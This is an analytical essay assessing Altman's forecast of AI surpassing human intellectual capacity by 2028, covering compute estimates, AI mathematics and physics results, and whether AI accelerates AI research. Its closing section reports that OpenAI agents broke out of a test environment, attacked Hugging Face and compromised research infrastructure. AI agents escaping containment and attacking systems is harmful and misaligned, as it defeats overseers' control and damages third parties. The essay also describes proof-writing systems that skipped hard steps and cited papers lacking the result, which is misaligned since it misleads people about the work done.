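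To cover a day's work for every person alive by the end of 2028, capacity would have to grow about 3.9-fold a year if a day's work takes 800,000 tokens, or about 8.5-fold if it takes 8 million. The lower rate is within reach. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that capacity for running agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the chips could generate about 1.3 million tokens per person per day at the end of 2028.

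This is probably the strongest numerical case for Altman's date, but it depends on favourable assumptions. Growth has to stay at 4.6-fold for three years, and a day's work has to take fewer than about 1.3 million tokens. Every AI chip in the world also has to run agents, with none left for research or training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and running models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

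Customers would also have to pay for all this. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the chips in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Their revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold a year. Prices could fall a long way, which would help, but there might also be more agents than anyone has work for.

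### Counting brains

A different approach compares chips with brains instead of counting tokens. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computing power would be enough to do everything a human brain can do. The unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second.

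Carlsmith relied most on a method that counts signals between brain cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, modelling the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, but warned that the science was "very far from settled". For example, when he scaled up from computer models of the retina, he got 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

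For machines, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. An H100 is specified to do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the running chips could together do about 3.2 × 10²² a second. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling every year, the dates are as follows.

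| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brains' worth of chips at the end of 2025 | Parity with 8.3 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | late 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | early 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | early 2035 |

Altman's date can be right only if matching a human brain takes no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate but well within his range.

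Under real conditions, these dates would be later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the H100 equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' rated specifications. If chips run at an eighth of their rated speed, roughly what Denain and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, parity comes nearly two years later. Growth may also be slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock of computing power grew at that rate, the central date would move from early 2031 to early 2032.

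The deeper objection is that hardware needs the right software, as Carlsmith himself says. A data centre could have the computing power of a million brains and run only simple software, such as a spam filter. Much of the world's AI hardware already does fairly routine work. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates suggest that around half of Meta's AI chips were choosing posts and adverts for its users in mid-2025.

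Brains do many things that language models don't, such as keeping a body upright on a bicycle, so counting brains can also understate what the machines can do. The chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 were equivalent to only about 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but Denain and colleagues estimated that the same chips could support 7 million digital workers. The two results differ by a factor of 70, so it is hard to put much trust in either method.

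### What the totals leave out

Altman said at the June event that OpenAI's heaviest user gets through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. That employee's usage is equivalent to a staff of nearly 14,000 by the speed-of-thought conversion, or between 400 and 4,200 by the task conversion. Even allowing for the tokens that the models only read, it is very hard to believe that one person is producing as much as a large company. Some of those tokens must go on dead ends, repeated attempts and work that nobody would have paid a human to do.

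Rising token counts are therefore an unreliable sign of rising capacity. Thompson reports that models which reason before answering use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many per request as its predecessor. Some of that increase is real intellectual work if the answers are better; otherwise the model is just wordier. Efficiency gains distort the count in the other direction, since a model that does the same job in half the tokens will appear to have done half as much work.

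Adding up copies of a model can also overstate their combined capacity, because they may share the same mistakes. If a model gets a question right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, a majority vote among three copies is right about 99.7% of the time. But if it gets 3% of questions wrong because of something it learned in training, every copy will make the same mistakes, and a million of them will still score 97%. Human researchers try a wide range of approaches because they have different teachers, hunches and rivalries, whereas a million copies of one model could easily try the same few, though different prompts and a mix of models would help.

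Some work is hard to divide because one step has to wait for another. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page concludes that this limit could slow progress even with millions of automated researchers. But if one copy of an AI learned something useful on the job and could pass it directly to the rest, millions of agents might pick up new skills much faster than any human workforce. Denain and colleagues think this could let AI fill the gaps in its abilities quickly.

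Quality is even harder to add up. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a hundred million AGIs would have an effect similar to doubling the American workforce if each were as productive as a typical American worker. Epoch AI's trial of today's agents on its own work suggests that they are not, at least across all tasks. Yet a proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades may be worth more than a trillion tokens of search summaries. There is no obviously right way to weigh the two against each other, and a total in tokens gives the summaries nearly all the weight.

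Altman spoke of capacity, which means what people or machines could do. The worked example compares the tokens machines actually produce with all the thinking people could do in a full working day, so it is biased against his forecast. Li and Bye's comparison is biased in its favour, because it assumes that every chip runs agents without a break and compares the result with the hours people actually work. A fair test would use either capacity or actual work for both. Actual work is easier to observe and more relevant, since idle agents would not change the world very much.

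Altman also said "intellectual", so he can reasonably leave out lifting, cooking and driving. But intellectual work is hard to separate from other work. A surgeon judges partly by touch, and a good teacher notices which child has stopped listening. A nurse who talks a frightened patient into taking a medicine uses intelligence that a count of words would barely capture. If the claim covers only work that someone can do at a computer, the human total should include only that work too. Li and Bye put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at about 100 million out of 342 million people. Even if the share were that high worldwide, which it surely is not, counting only knowledge workers would cut the human total by more than two thirds. At threefold annual growth, parity would then come at least a year sooner.

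An assessor at the end of 2028 should probably start with METR-style tasks from many occupations, including some that need eyesight or tact. The assessor could then measure how many tokens the best models of 2028 use for each day of human work they complete to a professional standard, since GPT-5's figures from 2025 will be long out of date. Dividing the tokens that models use on such work in a day by that number gives a count of digital workers. Altman's claim would be true, in a sense most people would recognise, if the count exceeded the number of human workers doing the same kinds of job.

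## The mathematics and physics results behind the forecast

In the keynote, Altman gave one piece of evidence for his forecast. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that in little more than a year AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics. This is broadly true, but he understated how good AI had been at mathematics at the start of that period, and the next day he apparently gave a higher score than OpenAI was claiming.

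According to Stellar Moments, Altman said at Express Adda that AI had been decent at high-school mathematics a year earlier and was competing in the hardest contests by the summer of 2025. The week before the interview, he said, it had solved seven of ten research problems set by mathematicians.

### School mathematics and the Olympiad

"Struggled" describes some of the AI of early 2025, but not the best of it. In September 2024, OpenAI tested two of its models on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, solved 13% of the problems, while o1, an early reasoning model, solved 83%. So OpenAI already had a model that was very good at school mathematics when Altman last visited India, and his milder wording in the interview is more accurate.

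Over a longer period, progress was as steep as he suggested. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalled that models had struggled with primary-school mathematics only a few years earlier. AI companies still used a set of these problems as a standard test in 2024.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school students, with entrants from more than 100 countries. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and must answer with proofs that can run to several pages. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). That was the minimum for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score.

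A DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, but it was specialised, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language for it. Scientific American described OpenAI's 2025 entrant as a general-purpose reasoning model. The difference matters for Altman's argument because a general model that gets better at mathematics might also get better at other things.

Olympiad problems are still a long way from research. Somebody has already solved each of them, and a gifted teenager can solve one in an afternoon. OpenAI's own Olympiad team described a large gap between the contest and real research breakthroughs.

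### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, created a test called First Proof to measure AI performance on real research. On 5 February 2026 they published ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but did not post the answers online until 13 February.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explained that the proofs had to be unpublished because models now search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether one has solved a problem or found the solution somewhere.

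Most of the questions were lemmas, small results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. The sixth, for example, asks whether every network contains a fairly large group of points that are only weakly linked to one another, under a precise definition of "weakly". Abouzaid and colleagues stressed that such questions cover only the last stage of research, after somebody has chosen the problem and developed the concepts. They pointed out that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had worked out a new way to deform them.

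The team gave the best public models one attempt at each question. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two, so it was a poor test of originality. An archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the answer to the first question, but the models could not fill in the gaps.

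On 14 February OpenAI posted ten attempted proofs from a stronger model that it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of them had a high chance of being correct. Experts then found a fault in the second proof. On 20 February OpenAI withdrew its claim to that one, leaving "at least five", and said that several others were still under review.

Altman claimed seven on stage that day. He may have been counting some of the answers still under review. Stellar Moments is also unreliable here, because it misnames the test and calls the problems unsolved, although the mathematicians had solved all of them. Either way, seven was too high. A later Scientific American article, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, also put OpenAI's total at five. It credited Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind, with six, although experts disagreed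 about one of them.

OpenAI's staff also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. Pachocki called the effort a "chaotic side-sprint" and admitted that the method was far from ideal.

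One of the hints was quite specific. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a review by a rival company, quotes a prompt for the sixth question that told the model to try "a BSS barrier type argument". BSS stands for Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who invented the method. Spielman and Srivastava were also on the First Proof team. A specialist might well have tried this method first, so the hint reveals little of the proof. But a person chose the approach, which is a large part of solving a problem.

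The second round of First Proof, in June, removed most of these doubts. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran all the tests themselves. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. Two or three expert referees then graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs from universities, which called public models many times and checked their work.

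Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This count combines four systems and covers different problems from Altman's seven, though Scientific American credited the best single system with six or seven. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for the whole set, and the most expensive university program cost $4,799.

The referees had serious complaints even about some of the answers they passed. Systems often wrote out the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one. Some of these answers followed his paper almost line by line, down to the letters he used as labels, without citing it. However, one system solved a problem about equations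 with random noise by a new method that impressed the referees.

Altman was right that AI could do some research-level mathematics in February 2026. At the time, this meant proving about half of a set of lemmas that experts had chosen, with experts available to help.

### The gluon formula

OpenAI announced its physics result six days before the keynote. The paper, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

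Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. The full calculation adds up a huge number of diagrams, and a "tree-level" calculation keeps only the simplest ones, which have no loops. Every gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. According to textbooks, the tree-level amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and the rest are plus.

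The textbook argument works by counting. Each of the *n* gluons has a polarisation, a vector that describes its spin state. Physicists can choose the reference direction freely, and with the right choice the polarisations cannot combine with one another. Each must then combine with a momentum, but the simplest diagrams supply at most *n* − 2 momenta, so the amplitude vanishes.

Guevara and colleagues showed that this argument fails when the gluons have a special alignment called half-collinear. The convenient reference direction is then unusable because it makes some polarisations infinite, and the amplitude is not zero.

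The half-collinear case requires either complex numbers for the momenta or Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time. In ordinary space and time, these amplitudes are still zero. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) mentions "specific conditions" but not the second time dimension, so a lay reader could easily think that a particle collider might detect the effect. Still, theorists often work in such settings because formulas can be simpler there.

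The human authors chose the problem and calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions for one kind of event, in which a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons. It then found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. The formula is a single product that always equals 1, −1 or 0. A stronger internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the result by hand, using a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

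Andrew Strominger, a Harvard physicist and one of the authors, had picked a problem the group was stuck on. They had tried it on ChatGPT the previous spring, and "it just fumbled", he told the Harvard Gazette (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, 2026). He said the group might have found the trick the next day, or never. His co-author Alexandru Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

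Physicists outside the project were also positive, although OpenAI published their comments and presumably chose whom to ask. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper journal-level research. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study had been curious about these interactions for fifteen years. He said he had long thought computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and that this problem was especially well suited to AI.

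Anthropic made a similar point more bluntly. The main idea, to look at the half-collinear case at all, came from the human authors and from earlier work by Edward Witten and others. So "derive novel results" fairly describes what the AI did with the formula, but it did not choose which case to study.

Later papers have built on the gluon result. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper and asked for the equivalent result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. It solved the problem with a theorem about networks and wrote a good first draft of the graviton paper, according to OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*. In March 2026, *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* extended the idea to theories with extra symmetries between particles.

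### Famous problems from May to November 2026

The problems that AI solved in February were little known outside their specialities. In May an internal OpenAI model settled a well-known one, the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of dots are placed on a flat sheet. A hundred dots in a row can give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid can give 180. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that even with the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. The model proved that some arrangements do better than that, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

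By July, mathematicians had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with the help of Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture concerns rules that move every point in space to a new position, using formulas built only from addition and multiplication. If such a rule changes all volumes by the same nonzero factor, a reverse rule exists near any given point. Mathematicians had conjectured that a single reverse rule would then work everywhere. The counterexample is a rule in three dimensions that meets the volume condition but sends different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would almost certainly have missed it.

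OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is more closely connected to computing. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. With the method taught in school, doubling the width of two square grids multiplies the work by eight. For very large grids, decades of better methods had reduced that factor to about 5.2, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 4. According to Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the company published a method in October that lowers the factor to about 4.76, and an AI-generated proof in November that no method can lower it further.

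The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,630, roughly 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts to. For a million, the square root is 1,000.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. He guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, rather than as an ordinary paper.

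The proof was too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians used software to check that every step was valid and that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, since a small error in the wording could have produced a different, easier theorem. They ran several independently written programs to check the steps, and all of them accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one finished in under 28 minutes. Volunteers also used two separate tools to compare the theorem's wording with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. The two versions matched exactly. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct.

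Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. OpenAI had already solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. Even so, forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10% chance that any more of the seven would be solved by the end of the year.

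Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis, without AI. He had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still working through it. If his proof is right, the AI proof does not meet the test Altman proposed in 2025, which was a discovery that people could not make on their own. The AI proof would still show AI working at the level of the best mathematicians alive.

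These proofs have also become cheap and numerous. In August, OpenAI solved ten open problems with an early version of its Astra model, and the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, according to the thezvi blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once.

Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of breakthroughs can make AI look better than it is. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids most of this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and then checking how many had been resolved. In six months of 2026, during the wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Djbinder also found no sign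 that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, as the unit distance and Jacobian results might suggest. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human ones over the past decade.

The trend Altman described in February was real, and later results have gone much further than the examples he gave. The correct score for First Proof, five or seven, now matters mainly as a check on how carefully he reports results.

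### From mathematics to other work

Altman used progress in mathematics and physics to support a forecast about systems that might run a major company. That is a big jump, because mathematics is unusually well suited to AI.

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that scored well. This works best when scoring is fast, cheap and accurate. A program can check a proof in Lean with almost no risk of error, and even the enormous Riemann proof took one checker less than half an hour. A drug trial takes years and can still produce a misleading result, and a chief executive's decisions are even harder to score.

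Mathematics also doesn't require physical experiments, so a model can try a million approaches to a theorem using only computers. But somebody has to make a new alloy to test whether it cracks in the cold.

In a discussion hosted by OpenAI, Tao and a fellow speaker said that AI can help most with mathematical problems whose solutions can be checked reliably, and that frontier research still depends on human judgement and careful choice of goals. The Riemann proof fits this description, since Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Recent trials in which AI models lost money running online businesses somewhat resemble that scenario.

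The best reply is that these skills have never been limited to problems whose answers a machine can check. OpenAI's Olympiad model was general-purpose and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Human experts had to judge the answers in both rounds of First Proof. The gluon formula came from a publicly available chatbot that OpenAI had not built for particle physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, went further after Alpöge's announcement. Williams quotes him as calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

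Laboratory science is a better test of this reply than more mathematics, because its answers have to come from experiments. The best-known success is AlphaFold, whose makers at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is a specialised system that learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so it provides little evidence about whether a general model that is good at proofs will also be good at biology.

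Some evidence about general models comes from OpenAI's November 2025 collection of case studies on GPT-5. In one of them, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz and colleagues had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. When they showed GPT-5 an unpublished chart, it identified a likely mechanism within minutes and suggested an experiment, and the results supported that mechanism. This is impressive, but it is a single case that OpenAI selected.

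The strongest example is probably an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi speech. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The model designed batches of chemical mixtures, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost by 40% from the best previous method.

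GPT-5 worked on a real laboratory problem there, and the robots' measurements would catch most plausible but wrong answers. But the task shared much of what makes mathematics easy to train on, since every test was fairly quick and cheap and produced a number. GPT-5 also improved a known process, which is a smaller achievement than discovering a new one. On this evidence, AI progress should spread fastest to fields where an experiment takes hours, such as parts of chemistry and molecular biology, and more slowly to fields where it takes years.

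This makes superhuman research in some fields by 2028 much easier to believe than a superhuman chief executive. A company cannot try 36,000 strategies and keep the best one. Developers can train models in simulated businesses instead, but a model can learn about real customers and rivals from a simulation only as far as its designers understood them.

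## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research suits AI for many of the same reasons that mathematics and some laboratory work do. Most of its experiments run on computers, many finish within hours, and they usually produce a score. Altman's remark about a faster takeoff depends on AI being useful for this work, and The Decoder connected the remark to OpenAI's use of its own models in research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), models help people build better models, which then help more, so progress could speed up without anyone hiring more researchers.

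By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic. It is much less certain that these gains will lead to further gains.

### The steps of the loop

Suppose researchers want a model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Somebody first has to decide that this problem deserves people and chips more than dozens of others. The researchers then design a fix, such as training the model on worked answers with a deliberate mistake, and an experiment to test it. They write the code, collect the data, and train one small model with the fix and another without it, watching both runs for crashes. They analyse the scores and judge whether the improvement would hold in a much larger model. If they think so, they have to persuade colleagues to add the fix to the company's next big training run. The cycle starts again when researchers use the new model to work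 on their next idea.

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents in the same way. In January 2026, most of that output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

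The share of planning is a slightly unfair measure because it counts tokens, and a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. So people were still making nearly all of the decisions, even though AI was doing much of the building and running.

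### What decides whether the loop accelerates

The first thing that matters is how much of the work AI can do. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, that part takes 8 hours. The other 20 hours are unchanged, so the whole project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times. Automating more of the work helps more than speeding up the part already automated. Doing 95% of the work ten times faster gives a speed-up of 6.9 times, while doing 80% a hundred times faster gives only 4.8.

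Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Dubach (2026) applied it to ordinary software development, where writing code is 25 to 35% of the work. By the formula, doubling the speed of coding would make the whole job just 14 to 21% faster.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, which is too pessimistic for research. When code takes less work to write, researchers can write more of it and try things they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, cites as evidence Anthropic's figure that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If they had once spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, their code output could at most have doubled.

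Kwa therefore used a formula in which one kind of work can partly replace another. If researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI and now produce *M* times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of *M* to the power β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that is about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as one rough estimate suggests, the answer falls to about 2.

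The pace of research also depends on computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kwa used a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, researchers have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research with the same chips. If compute triples in a year, that alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast.

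Diminishing returns are the third. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of economic growth in 1995, and people who study RSI use versions of it. In a simple version, *A* is the level of AI capability and *E* is the total research effort:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E* / *A*^β

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find (unrelated to Kwa's β). *E* ordinarily grows because companies hire people and buy chips, but in the loop it also grows because *A* does. If *E* is proportional to *A*^α, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(α − β). Progress speeds up if α is larger than β and slows if it is smaller.

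The same condition is easier to see in doublings. Each time capability doubles, research effort and the work needed for the next doubling each go up by some factor. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| Case | Effort after each doubling | Work needed for the next doubling | Length of successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop accelerates | 2× | 1.5× | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months |
| Loop holds steady | 1.5× | 1.5× | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
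| Loop fades | 1.5× | 2× | 12, 16, 21 and 28 months |

In the accelerating case, the intervals never total more than 48 months, however many doublings there are. Real progress would hit some other limit first, but this is why a fairly small difference between two growth factors can separate a fast takeoff from an ordinary one.

Limited compute makes it harder for AI progress to accelerate. If each doubling of capability doubles the useful labour but the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises only 1.46 times by Greenblatt's rule. If each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes slightly longer, so progress slows very gradually even though AI does more of the research every year.

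AI can therefore speed up research without making progress keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that a constant boost from AI will not even sustain a faster pace for long, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The boost has to keep growing to maintain the pace.

### What OpenAI had shown by February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work, two weeks before Altman's keynote. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

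The details are more modest. Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its training run, track patterns during training and suggest fixes. Engineers used it to find bugs in the software that connects it to its tools, and to adjust the number of chips when traffic surged. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn, the model wrote simple programs to search the session logs for signs such as clarifying questions and annoyed users, ran them on all the logs and wrote up the result. A data scientist used it to build charts, and to summarise thousands of data points in under three minutes.

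Most of the work OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex doing belongs to the running and analysing phases of research, with some building. OpenAI did not describe the model choosing a research direction or inventing a training method. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement, and noted that some other software companies were already using AI for similar jobs.

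OpenAI's staff were impressed, and many said their jobs were fundamentally different from two months earlier. But the company did not say how much sooner the model arrived as a result of using it in its own development. In February, Altman had a believable mechanism for a faster takeoff and some good anecdotes, but no public measurement of the size of the effect.

### OpenAI's figures from September 2026

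According to the September report, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

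The first figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a major improvement in the same time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) incorrectly described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) noted that the number may sound like three additional researchers.

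The number of hours agents work doesn't directly measure how much they speed up research. One researcher can set four agents to work on the same bug, and those agents can start others, adding many hours without much extra progress. People also spend part of their day instructing agents and checking their work. The average hides large differences between researchers, some of whom use over ten times as much agent time as the median researcher. On the other hand, an agent often works several times faster than a person on a task it can do, so it can accomplish more in an hour than a researcher would.

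If each of the 3.1 agent-workdays were worth a full day from a skilled researcher in every phase of the work, a generous assumption, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour. By Greenblatt's rule, research with the same chips would then go about 2.2 times faster, not four times. If an agent-workday were worth a quarter of a researcher's day, research would go less than 1.4 times faster. The rule is also meant for people who work faster, and adding agents that work in parallel usually helps less than speeding people up.

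OpenAI reported some signs closer to actual research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This suggests that agents had spared researchers from waiting for help with problems such as broken training runs, but researchers may still have to wait for chips.

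The most informative figures are the agents' success rates. OpenAI had another AI agent classify sessions by outcome and by how long the work would have taken a person, and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

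OpenAI claims, based on its own measurements, to have built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The claim is plausible, since human interns also need a lot of help and "under human direction" allows for it. But a task of a few days is several times longer than the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which the agents already needed frequent steering. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that finishes only one three-day task in five would arguably meet it. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder because the system must deliver larger projects largely on its own.

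### Cuts to training after the July incident

OpenAI also had to slow some of its training that summer because of its own agents. Kahn reports that a swarm of them had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its strongest models, the Astra class, went to testing the new safety and security measures.

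On 7 August it added restrictions for Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only around 2%.

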